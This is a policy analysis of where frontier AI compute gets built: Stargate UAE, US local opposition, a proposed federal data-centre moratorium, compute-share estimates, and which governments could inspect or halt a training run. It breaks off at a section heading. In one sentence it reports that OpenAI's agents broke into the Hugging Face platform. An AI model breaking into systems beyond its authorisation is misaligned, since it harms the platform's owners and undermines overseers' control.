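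Humain now plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and says the war has not delayed its plans, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report on Gulf data centres in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. In September the company was trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion. It would need far more to build what it has planned, since Epoch AI estimates that Stargate UAE costs about $38 billion for one gigawatt.

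### Did American opposition send the campus to Abu Dhabi?

The dates suggest that local opposition in the United States did not drive the decision to build in Abu Dhabi. The two governments announced the campus in May 2025, more than a year before New York's moratorium and before most of the growth in local bans. Data Center Watch had by then counted $18 billion of blocked projects in the United States, compared with an expected cost of about $30 billion for Stargate UAE alone. Emirati leaders had discussed AI infrastructure with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as early as 2024, and Microsoft's deal with G42 was also made that year.

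A better explanation is that OpenAI needs enormous amounts of capital and Abu Dhabi has it. MGX, an investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, has raised close to $50 billion and invests in OpenAI, xAI, chips and data centres (Dina, 2026, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*). By November 2026, funds in the region were reportedly discussing whether to join a new OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Emirati money also pays for data centres in the United States, so the deal is hard to describe as a replacement for building there.

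Diplomacy was just as necessary, because the campus needed American approval to obtain Nvidia chips. The UAE's energy also helped, and is one reason the Arabian Peninsula does well in the model by Qu and colleagues.

No public evidence links the campus to a particular American project that residents had stopped. The best evidence that local opposition helped push the campus abroad is Just Security's description of the Gulf as offering American companies "an escape from regulatory roadblocks at home", but that phrase covers slow permits and grid connections as well as protests. Brookings treats local opposition as one constraint among several, and notes that the United States is still one of the fastest places in the world to get power to a data centre.

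The UAE would have wanted the campus, and OpenAI the money, even if no one in the United States had opposed data centres. The project probably needed both Emirati capital and American export approval to go ahead in anything like its present form.

Opposition could matter more for the 4 gigawatts still to come. A company deciding in 2027 whether to take space in the UAE will have seen both the 2026 ballot results and the attacks on Amazon's data centres. OpenAI, at least, has not given up on American sites. Two days after the November elections, it promised to listen to communities about its data centres, which it now calls "compute campuses" (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI promises to listen to communities on data centres after election result*).

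## The proposed federal moratorium on AI data centres

A developer refused by one county can build in another county, in another state or, if the United States allows the chip exports, in a country such as the UAE. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced on 25 March 2026, is meant to prevent all three. It would halt construction of AI data centres throughout the United States until Congress regulated AI, and ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. Neither chamber has voted on it.

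Most local opponents of data centres give local reasons, but the bill's findings begin with the risks of AI itself. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and two open letters calling for limits on AI development.

### What the bill would stop

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", which it does not define. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver 20 kilowatts to a single rack, whether or not the site runs AI. Connected sites under common ownership count as one.

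This definition would cover more than AI companies. El Capitan, a US government supercomputer for nuclear weapons research, draws about 30 megawatts and uses liquid cooling, and the bill has no exemption for government or scientific machines. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, a critique of the bill, also calls the definition too broad.

Under the bill, construction "may not commence or proceed", so companies would have to stop work already underway. Microsoft, for example, would not be able to finish expanding its Fairwater site in Wisconsin. The halt would also apply to "upgrading" existing sites.

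The Energy Department could issue subpoenas and inspect sites, and would publish quarterly reports on each site's finances, energy, water, emissions and jobs. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that moratoriums work only if governments use the time to gather data and make the industry more transparent. The quarterly reports would provide some of that information, but they need not cover the models that companies train. The bill also sets no fines for breaking the moratorium, so the government would probably have to ask a court to stop a company that kept building.

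### The laws that would lift it

The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress expressly ended it in laws that met three sets of conditions:

- the federal government reviews AI products and approves them before release;
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, partly through policies to prevent job losses;
- new data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies and create union jobs, and the communities they affect can reject them.

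A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of these conditions, so their force is political. The sponsors are relying on the industry's need for new sites, which would give AI companies a reason to accept regulation they might otherwise resist.

The first condition covers the release of a product but not its training, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without anyone's approval, unless Congress went further than the bill requires.

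### Training and upgrades at existing sites

The proposed moratorium would not limit what companies do in data centres that are already running, so training could continue at New Carlisle and Colossus 2. A company that needed more capacity for training could link several existing sites for one run or move chips from inference, though it would then serve fewer customers.

Leahy and Alfour argue that companies could also put more money into better algorithms. Their essay, *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, was written for ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. The essay cites an estimate that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 to train, and that an equivalent model now costs about $73. Some of that saving presumably comes from better chips, which the moratorium could restrict, so the comparison probably overstates how much algorithms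 alone could save.

The bill doesn't define "upgrading", but its definition of a data centre includes equipment such as server racks, so replacing old chips with new ones probably counts as an upgrade. If a court decided otherwise, existing sites could keep adding computing capacity. At the rates Epoch AI has recorded for the largest sites, computing capacity per watt doubles about every 23 months, so new chips could roughly double a site's capacity in two years without using more electricity. Even if installing new chips did count as an upgrade, companies would dispute whether replacing a broken chip with a newer model was a repair.

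### Would companies build abroad instead?

The bill would allow American companies to build data centres abroad, but its export controls are meant to deprive them of the hardware to do so. From the day it became law, the Commerce Department would have to prohibit exports of chips, servers and networking equipment for AI use to any country without laws comparable to those that would lift the moratorium. The ban would also cover re-exports between foreign countries and transfers within a country, so American chips already in Malaysia could not lawfully pass to a new AI user there.

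The export clause answers much of the objection that compute would move abroad. Leahy and Alfour suggest that American companies could relocate construction to the UAE, but they do not consider this clause. Under the bill, G42 and its partners could not import the chips for the rest of the Abu Dhabi campus unless the UAE passed comparable laws. That would be difficult because union jobs are one of the conditions and the UAE bans trade unions.

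*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders's Senate office, 2026) summarises the test for other countries as safeguards on AI safety, workers and the environment. The bill itself is stricter, because the laws it uses for comparison also rule out subsidies and let communities reject data centres. Even the EU's AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to get government approval before release. Few countries, if any, would qualify at first. If one did, American companies could build there while construction at home was frozen, and the new compute would at least be under a government that regulated AI.

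However, the bill does not specify how closely foreign laws must match, or who decides. The Commerce Department would presumably decide, and officials who disliked the law could accept weak foreign rules as comparable. The present administration exempted approved buyers in the UAE from chip licences in July. The clause also would not stop the use of chips already abroad, and American developers could rent time on them.

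The bill would have the least effect on companies that don't need American chips. Exporters already need a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies, so the bill would add little direct pressure on China. Chinese developers that rent American chips in places such as Johor would lose access to new ones, but developers using Huawei's chips would be unaffected.

China could not quickly replace the chips the United States withheld, because Huawei has few to spare. But the moratorium could last for years, and Asterisk argues that sustained export controls can push countries such as China to develop more efficient chips and independent supply chains. China could then catch up while American companies were unable to build data centres. Asterisk favours using American influence over chips to negotiate on AI safety rather than to advance American labour and environmental priorities.

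### Is the moratorium worth the cost?

The sponsors want the moratorium to slow AI down enough "to give democracy a chance to catch up", as Sanders's office put it. The bill's findings quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who have both said they would support slowing down if other countries did too. Perhaps the best argument for the bill's design is that it would bind all American companies at once, whereas a company that pauses alone may lose its lead. The export clause would also put pressure on foreign companies that rely on American chips.

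Opponents reply that a moratorium would help China. *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026) reports that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said it would wave a "surrender flag" to China, and that the Democratic senator John Fetterman agreed. In *A data center moratorium would be a gift to China*, Kimball argues that the contest depends on which country's platforms developers adopt, and that a late entrant can fail even with excellent products, as Microsoft did with its Windows Phone. He also points to Huawei, which leads in 5G equipment and supplies even large parts of Europe. The export clause strengthens his argument, because countries cut off from American hardware would have more reason to wait for Chinese alternatives.

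The Gulf states have less to gain. They could keep the chips they have, which would become more valuable as new capacity grew scarce, but they could not expand far without American supplies.

Leahy and Alfour share the sponsors' fear of superintelligence, by which they mean AI powerful enough to outcompete humanity. They would ban it everywhere, but they call a domestic ban on data centres "unilateral disarmament" because computing power also has military, scientific and economic uses. They propose an international agreement that would take effect only once enough countries had joined, so no country would have to stop first. Members would monitor each other and penalise countries that refused, for example with export controls. The moratorium's main advantage over a treaty is that Congress could pass it without waiting for other countries.

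Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, objects to the domestic economic cost of a ban on construction. In *Press Play To Continue*, he expects such a ban to crash the AI market and calls pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics".

### An alliance between local opponents and AI safety advocates

The bill's supporters include people who object to data centres themselves and people who fear what companies will train in them. *Congress*, a letter that the environmental group Food & Water Watch asks supporters to send to their representatives, backs the bill because of water use, energy costs, the climate and disruption to communities. The letter does not mention dangerous models. *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, describes local resistance as the beginning of a working-class coalition against the technology industry, with a moratorium as its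 most immediate demand.

These groups might accept very different compromises. Many neighbours might accept a better-designed project, but the training run would still go ahead. Strict federal testing of models might satisfy AI safety advocates without reducing the noise for neighbours. The bill requires Congress to address both groups' concerns before lifting the moratorium. Congress could still settle with one group alone, and it would probably choose the neighbours because they have far more votes.

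Some AI safety writers favour an alliance anyway. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground* questions whether a moratorium is good policy, but says parts of one could be tolerable if it strengthened the opposition to AI and gave safety advocates a stake in that opposition. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that hedged demands, such as asking AI companies to pause if everyone else does, have limited appeal, while stopping a data centre is a much simpler demand. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* advises engaging carefully with public anger, because people hate being told what to think, and warns that correcting local opponents' claims can alienate them.

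Andy Masley, who is worried about advanced AI, has publicly corrected many of those claims, and people ask him why he doesn't go along with the misconceptions for the sake of safety. He sees the backlash as a chance to interest more people in AI, but doubts that it will make AI safer by itself. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, written before the sponsors published the bill, predicts that a temporary moratorium would do little to slow AI. It also warns that linking AI safety to weak environmental arguments and left-wing populism could make more important regulation harder to pass.

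Others doubt that the two groups have enough in common. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* contrasts them with the climate movement, whose members disagree about a lot but share the goal of limiting warming. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) consider local objections legitimate but worry that they distract from AI companies' power, which would remain even if no more data centres were built.

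### Prospects in Congress

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, according to her House office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The Senate version had received no hearings by August, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

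Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and two weeks later a group of current and incoming House members held a press conference to urge passage of the moratorium (Times Republican, 2026, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*). Party leaders have been more cautious. In July the Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, told union officials that Democrats "have not said, 'Don't build data centers'" (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*). Building unions see the projects as a source of jobs, and President Trump could veto any bill that passed (Gioino, 2026, *Voters want relief from rising power bills*). Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

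Even a mild bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, failed in the Senate in September. It would have required states to consider making data centres pay for their own electricity infrastructure, and it won 57 of the 60 votes it needed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate* (2026). *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Schumer had called the bill "toothless", so the vote partly reflected Democrats' wish for a stronger law.

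Two of the most influential converts to a moratorium have not tied it to AI regulation. Frank Pallone, who is in line to chair the House committee responsible for energy, told Siegel that he would first seek rules on pollution, siting and electricity bills, and might turn to a moratorium if that failed. In November, Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a moratorium. His spokesperson said it should last until Congress guaranteed that data centres would not raise electricity rates, according to a Washington Examiner story on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page.

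Hawley does worry about AI safety. He opened an investigation into OpenAI after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). His support suggests a moratorium is less tied to the left than some safety writers feared. But if Congress adopted his condition or Pallone's, companies could resume building without any new limit on the models they train.

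## Whether local opposition has moved frontier compute

The United States has been gaining share of the world's AI compute while opposition to data centres has spread. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (27 October 2026), which draws on customs records, estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, puts the American share of new compute at 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. If the American share of new compute is higher than its share of existing compute, its share of the total must be rising.

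An earlier estimate, by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, put the American share at almost three quarters in May 2025, with 14 per cent in China and less than 5 per cent in the European Union. That estimate counted large computing clusters, whereas the newer figure of 72 per cent is based on shipments of chips, so the difference between them does not mean that the American share fell.

Smuggling makes the national figures less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). The middle estimate is about a third of China's compute but about 3 per cent of all the AI compute sold worldwide by then. Some of those chips probably passed through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Some of the hardware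 that appears to have gone to Malaysia may therefore be in China.

Ownership has also become more American. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. These companies also have data centres abroad, so their share would stay the same if they moved chips from Virginia to Johor.

These figures cannot yet reflect most of the local opposition. An American AI data centre takes about 24 months from approval to running chips, so many of the chips delivered in early 2026 probably went to sites approved in 2024, before most of the growth in local bans.

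### The largest sites

All the sites that Epoch AI names as record holders for computing capacity since August 2024 are in the United States. The list begins with Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, with 80,000 H100-equivalents. The first Colossus had 200,000 by February 2025, and New Carlisle took the lead that June with 300,000. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus have also held the record.

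In November 2026 Epoch AI called Colossus 2 the world's largest AI data centre. New Carlisle ranked first by power, but Colossus 2 has more computing capacity, presumably because its chips do more work per watt. In May xAI planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Other regions are far behind the United States. China had three of the 60 largest sites in July 2026, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe appeared to have less combined computing power than New Carlisle alone. Italy, Australia and South Korea had no large AI sites publicly known to be running.

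Epoch AI's list has grown quickly, so its totals are hard to compare over time. In July it covered just over 60 sites with 27 per cent of the world's AI compute, and by September 86 sites with 44 per cent. Most of that increase probably came from adding sites to the list. By 18 November it had 96 sites, 76 running and 20 under construction, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*.

National shares of AI compute are also only a rough guide to frontier compute, because much of the world's AI compute is used for other things, such as choosing what people see on social media. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta) used less than half of the world total for frontier AI at the end of 2025. So a country could gain a lot of AI compute without hosting any frontier training.

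### How much compute Stargate UAE adds

The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would hold about 253,000 H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than the first Colossus. That is about 1.6 per cent of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were running worldwide at the end of 2025, if installation took three months. The share would be about 1.3 per cent of an often-quoted world total of 20 million, from May 2026, but that total counts all the chips manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, including those not yet running.

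The world total has since roughly doubled. Liang reported that the sites on Epoch AI's list in July had about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 per cent of the world total, which implies about 44 million worldwide. That estimate could be somewhat high, because the 12 million may include sites under construction. The world's stock tripled in 2025, and if it kept growing at that rate, the total would have been between 35 and 38 million in July. On either estimate, Stargate UAE's first phase is 0.6 or 0.7 per cent of world compute, and by December the share was probably closer to 0.5 per cent. The share would be zero if no chips are running there yet.

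The site would add proportionally more to OpenAI's compute than to the world's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the first phase would have added about 15 per cent to that total. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year. If that continued in 2026, the first phase would add about 4 per cent to OpenAI's total at the end of the year.

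The full gigawatt, which Epoch AI expects in early 2028, would provide about 2 million H100-equivalents. That would be about 1.1 per cent of the world's AI compute if the total keeps tripling every year. It would be about 1.5 per cent if growth follows the slower trend Epoch AI has found since 2024, in which the compute added each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year.

### Carnegie's model of where to build

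Companies might still find it more profitable to build abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, modelled the finances of the same 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. They compared the United States and the UAE with Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

For each country, the model estimates the cost of the chips, buildings, cooling and power equipment, and the yearly cost of electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes. It compares these costs with 12 years of revenue plus the estimated value of the business afterwards. The modelled site uses Nvidia's GB200 chips, which customers rent 70 per cent of the time for $10 an hour each. The results average two versions of the project, one that waits for a grid connection and one that starts with its own gas turbines.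 The data come from public sources, investment research and interviews with people in the industry.

In this model, an American site is worth about $10 billion over its life. The table shows how much of that value it would lose if one thing changed.

| Change | Loss in value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | 877 |
| 12-month delay | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| 6-month delay | 353 |
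| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| 3-month delay | 178 |
| 20 per cent tariff on servers, partly passed on to buyers | 172 |
| Extra cooling in a hot climate | 60 |

A finished site of this size earns nearly $200 million a month, so a year's delay postpones about $2.4 billion of revenue. The owner still earns most of it later, so the loss in value is much smaller, but the owner may also pay interest on money already spent. Location affects other costs less than it affects the cost of delay, because chips and related equipment make up most of the construction budget and cost about the same everywhere.

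The exact amounts deserve some caution. In the table, the first six months of delay cost $353 million, the next six $190 million, and the six after that $334 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put more weight on the trends than on any specific figure. Revenue matters more than location. A 5 per cent increase in revenue would raise a site's value by about 8.5 per cent, while building in the UAE instead of the United States would raise it by 3.5 per cent.

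### Time to power and the ranking of countries

The Carnegie estimates put time to power at 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The model ranks the UAE first, the United States second and Germany last.

Small changes in speed can reorder the countries:

- If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.
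- If American projects were nine months faster, the United States would overtake the UAE.
- If Indian projects were a year faster, India would rise from fifth to second.

Slower data centre construction in the United States would help some democracies as well as the Gulf. Finland and Canada have cold climates and cheap power, so they could attract projects even without the UAE's freedom from local politics.

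The main ranking leaves out the Iran war, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues examined separately. In their short-war scenario, projects in the UAE take six months longer, construction costs excluding computing equipment rise by 10 per cent, and war insurance costs 0.5 per cent of the investment each year. The UAE site is worth about 1.7 per cent less than the American one. In their prolonged-war scenario, the delay is a year, those construction costs rise by 20 per cent, and insurance costs 1 per cent a year. The UAE falls to sixth in the ranking, 7.8 per cent behind the United States.

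The delay to Stargate UAE's first phase has been shorter than even the short-war scenario assumes, and the war may not have caused it.

### Grid queues compared

Most of the difference in speed between countries comes from electricity, and residents have little control over the queue for a grid connection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compiled the following connection waits from the IEA and local reporting.

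| Place | Reported wait |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | Up to 10 years |
| Germany | Up to 7 years |
| Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years |
| United Kingdom | 5 to 7 years |
| Kanto, the region around Tokyo | More than 5 years |
| Spain | 3 to 5 years |
| California | 3 years |
| Malaysia | Less than 3 years |
| Italy | Less than 3 years |
| Queensland, Australia | More than 2 years |
| United States as a whole | 1 to 3 years |

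These figures mix typical waits with the longest ones, so they don't give a precise ranking. But a developer can shorten the wait considerably by moving within a country. The wait at an average American site is one to three years, so a large project could save more than four years by leaving Northern Virginia for another part of the United States.

The model's time to power is much shorter than many of these waits because developers can start with behind-the-meter power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that starting this way saves a year or more, and that without it American timelines would look more like Germany's. They also cite a finding that about 30 per cent of planned American data centres expect to generate power on site.

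Local opposition to gas turbines could therefore slow data centre construction in the US more than opposition to the buildings does. If a court ruled that temporary turbines need air permits before they can run, as the NAACP argues in Southaven, developers in other states might lose some of the time that turbines now save them.

### What the model leaves out

The Carnegie model is a poor test of the effect of local opposition because most opposition happens before the period it measures. That period, called time to power, begins when a project has all its major permits and a confirmed power supply. The model excludes site selection, land permits and planning because these steps are difficult to compare across countries and companies often keep them private.

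The model allows 24 months for everything after rezoning but leaves out the rezoning itself, which took the developers of the Digital Gateway in Virginia 29 months. They then lost the rezonings in court. In India, which the model ranks fifth, Colt began operating a 100-megawatt data centre in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

The model also assumes that the developer has already chosen a fairly welcoming place, so the American estimate reflects states like Texas. A new moratorium in Massachusetts would not change the result, because the developer would not have built there. The United States would fall to fifth only if delays spread to the states that developers prefer. The halt to grid connections in Texas, which came after Carnegie published the model, could have that effect if it lasts.

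A delay at one site need not delay the company, because a developer that expects trouble can prepare several sites at once and build on whichever is ready first. In a year-long dispute, it would then lose its work on one site rather than the $543 million it would lose if it had nowhere else to build. That figure is more realistic for a company that has already ordered chips or has no other site with power.

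The other weakness is that the modelled site is too small for frontier training. A country that can connect 100 megawatts in two years may take much longer to connect a gigawatt. Turbines can also supply a few hundred megawatts more easily than several gigawatts.

A larger site would probably favour countries with large grids. A 5-gigawatt site running at full power all year would use about 44 terawatt-hours of electricity. That equals about 1 per cent of American generation in 2023, but more than 5 per cent of the six Gulf monarchies' combined generation.

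Some of the largest American sites have also been built faster than the model's average. The first phase of OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, was running about 16 months after construction began, and the company got its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying. Amazon had nearly 500 megawatts running at New Carlisle within 18 months. Both sites were faster than the model's 22-month figure for the UAE, though the times are measured from slightly different starting points.

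Phillips-Robins and colleagues do not list export licences among the inputs, even though the first licences for the Abu Dhabi campus took about five months. Including them would weaken the UAE's position, at least for companies that still need a licence.

### What happened to the capacity

The cases differ in who refused the data centres and in what the developers did next.

| Case | Source of the refusal or limit | Result for capacity |
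|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Grid operator, under a direction from the energy regulator | Some cancelled and some delayed; other projects planned outside Dublin |
| Amsterdam region | Elected councils, and later the high-voltage grid | Some delayed; growth elsewhere in the Netherlands |
| Zeewolde | Voters and senators, before Meta withdrew | Cancelled; no known replacement |
| Singapore | National government, through its control of land | Some moved abroad, much of it to Johor |
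| Digital Gateway, Virginia | Residents' lawsuits, then a new county board | Cancelled; no known replacement |
| Dominion's queue, Virginia | Electricity utility | Delayed; some growth elsewhere in Virginia and in other states |
| New York | Governor | State permits paused; no named project affected |
| Other American bans | Councils and voters | Some cancelled or delayed; destinations mostly unknown |
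| Memphis and Southaven | Utility's lack of power; residents and civil rights groups opposed the turbines | Little or no delay; some turbines placed in Mississippi |
| Abu Dhabi | No local refusal; American export controls | New capacity; no known link to a refused American project |
| Federal moratorium | Congress, if it passes the bill | None so far |

Singapore is the only case with strong evidence that capacity moved abroad. Residents had the clearest effect at Zeewolde and the Digital Gateway, while grid operators and utilities caused most of the delays in Ireland and many in Virginia.

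Europe probably had little frontier compute for local opposition to displace. In 2025 the EU asked companies to express interest in building large AI sites ("gigafactories"), and it received 76 responses that June. OpenAI's site at Abilene received its first chips the same month and was running about 100,000 of them by December. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that construction of the EU's sites had not begun more than a year after the programme was announced, which they blame on the EU's slow process, not local objections.

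### What would show that opposition caused a move

A company that builds in Texas after losing a vote in Virginia may have planned to build in both places. Good evidence that opposition moved frontier compute would have to show four things:

- The company had a realistic prospect of getting power, money and chips for a particular site.
- Residents stopped the project there, or officials did so in response to them.
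- The company then put similar capacity somewhere else that it would not otherwise have built.
- The capacity was large enough for frontier training, and the company meant to use it for that.

Internal documents comparing possible sites would be the best evidence for the third point. Public statements are weaker evidence, because companies have reason to blame local politics when they want faster permits and to say nothing when they expect to build nearby. The order of events can rule out some claims, since opposition that began in 2026 cannot explain a decision made in 2025.

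No case meets all four conditions. Johor comes closest to showing that capacity moved, but residents did not cause Singapore's refusal, the evidence covers the industry as a whole rather than a specific project that relocated, and none of the capacity is known to have a role in frontier training.

Zeewolde and the Digital Gateway each involved a specific project and strong local opposition, but neither project has a known replacement site, so neither case shows that opposition moved compute elsewhere. Ireland doesn't show this either, mainly because the grid operator caused the halt there.

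Among frontier training sites, xAI's Colossus 2 is the closest to a case of local opposition moving compute. Hostility in Memphis may have led xAI to put the turbines that power it in Mississippi, but the chips stayed in Memphis.

The Abu Dhabi campus fails on timing, because the two governments announced it before most of the American bans.

### Moves that leave no record

Local opposition may have affected where frontier compute is built, even though no case has been proven. A developer that expects a hostile council may never apply, so counts of cancellations miss the project, and the developer has little reason to publish the places it rejected. Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute the speed of American construction to developers avoiding political and bureaucratic obstacles by picking friendly states, often far from large cities. That suggests local opposition already affects which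 parts of the United States get frontier sites, although cheap land and power would attract companies to many of the same places.

Moves abroad would be easier to notice, because a gigawatt site is visible in satellite images and its chips usually appear in customs records. But if one gigawatt site planned for the United States opened abroad in early 2028, the American share of world compute would fall by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points. That is smaller than the gap between the two estimates of the American share, so researchers would have to find the individual project to detect the move.

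Larger losses are possible. According to the tracker Relae, community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, with an announced value of $64 billion. At Stargate UAE's estimated cost of $38 billion a gigawatt, that would build about 1.7 gigawatts. If the developers left the cost of chips out of their announcements, as some do, the capacity could be several times larger. It could also be much smaller, since companies do not always build what they announce, and some of the projects may have had nothing to do with AI.

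Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026. Losing a gigawatt or two every quarter could affect frontier developers if the lost sites were meant for them and no other American county would accept the projects. Many of the sites that councils refused in 2026 would not have opened until 2028, so chip shipments that year should be the first good evidence of whether companies replaced those sites abroad.

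## Which governments could inspect or stop a training run

The location of a training run determines which police can enter the building, but other governments may still have authority over the developer, the operator or the supply of chips. To compare these powers, suppose officials learn that a developer is training a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The run uses the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips for three months. If the chips work at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, they will perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, each a single addition or multiplication.

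The table shows which governments could inspect or stop a training run in each of four settings. California appears because the American developer in the example has its headquarters there, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

| | American developer in Texas | American developer and operator in Abu Dhabi | Emirati developer and operator in Abu Dhabi | Chinese tenant in Johor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | US, Texas, California | UAE, US, California | UAE | Malaysia, China, the operator's home country |
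| Enter the building | US, Texas | UAE | UAE | Malaysia |
| Cut the power | Texas, mainly in grid emergencies | UAE | UAE | Malaysia |
| Withhold chips | No export licence needed | US | US | US |
| Punish the company | US, Texas, California | UAE, US, California | UAE; US through trade restrictions | Malaysia, China; US through trade restrictions |

### An American developer in Texas

American officials could easily reach a site in Texas, but they might lack legal grounds to stop the run. Congress has not required developers to get permission before training a model. FBI agents could search the building within hours of getting a warrant, but to get one they would have to show a judge probable cause to believe it held evidence of a crime. That would be easier if the model had already broken into someone's computers than if it were only capable of helping a terrorist. Prosecutors could also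 subpoena the developer's records, but the developer could contest the subpoena for weeks or months.

The president may also be able to demand information under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies. In 2023 President Biden used it to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A later president could issue a similar order if the Act's powers were in force, but Congress renews most of them only for limited periods.

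Texas has its own AI law, in force since January 2026, which applies to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in the state. The attorney general can demand information after a complaint, but must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. Among other things, the law bans developing AI with the intent to encourage violence or crime. A reckless developer without that intent would probably not break it.

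Texas would struggle to justify cutting a data centre's power to stop a training run. Under a 2025 state law, large sites that connect to the grid from 2026 must be able to reduce their demand when the grid operator orders it in an emergency. The law is meant to protect the grid and doesn't address what the computers are doing. A site with its own gas turbines could also keep running. The governor could declare a disaster, which would let him commandeer private property, but no governor has tried this against an AI company.

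If the government showed that the run was breaking a law, a judge could order the developer to stop it after only days, or could take much longer. In the Southaven case, the court had not ruled on an injunction against xAI's turbines by the end of October, six months after the NAACP sued.

### The same developer in Abu Dhabi

If the same developer trained its model in Abu Dhabi, an American search warrant would have no force there. Emirati prosecutors can order searches, and state-controlled companies supply the electricity, so the UAE could probably enter the site or cut its power within a day.

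The United States could still give orders to the companies, though some of its power to do so has been disputed in court. In 2013 Microsoft refused to give American prosecutors a customer's emails because it stored them in Dublin, and it won on appeal in 2016. Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires American cloud and communications companies to hand over customers' data under a valid order wherever they store it. The dispute lasted more than four years, but a company that challenged such an order today would have a much weaker case.

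The developer could probably stop the run faster than either government. Its engineers can usually control the chips remotely, so the chips could be idle within minutes if an American court ordered the company to stop and it obeyed. If the developer refused, an American operator could suspend its access. Both companies have executives and assets in the United States, which gives them good reason to comply.

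Withholding chips would be too slow to stop a three-month run, because the developer already has the chips it needs. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on further exports very quickly. In August 2022, it told Nvidia by letter that exports of its best AI chips to China needed licences with immediate effect. It could also end the exemption that lets approved companies in the UAE receive chips without licences.

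### An Emirati developer in Abu Dhabi

If G42 developed the model and operated the site, there would be no American company that the United States could order to stop the training run. The UAE could enter the building, cut the power and punish G42, but it might not want to, because the company's chairman is the UAE's own national security adviser.

American officials might see the run through G42's monitoring system, if the company kept using it. They could then threaten to cut off G42's supply of chips, or put it on the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. Either would hurt G42 if it planned to keep expanding, and the threat alone might be enough to make it stop the run. If G42 ignored the threat, the run would probably finish before a lack of new chips had any effect.

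The terms under which G42 gets its chips may lead it to sell a majority stake to American companies by April 2027. If it did, the United States could give orders to the new owners, but the UAE would still control the land and the electricity.

### A Chinese tenant in Johor

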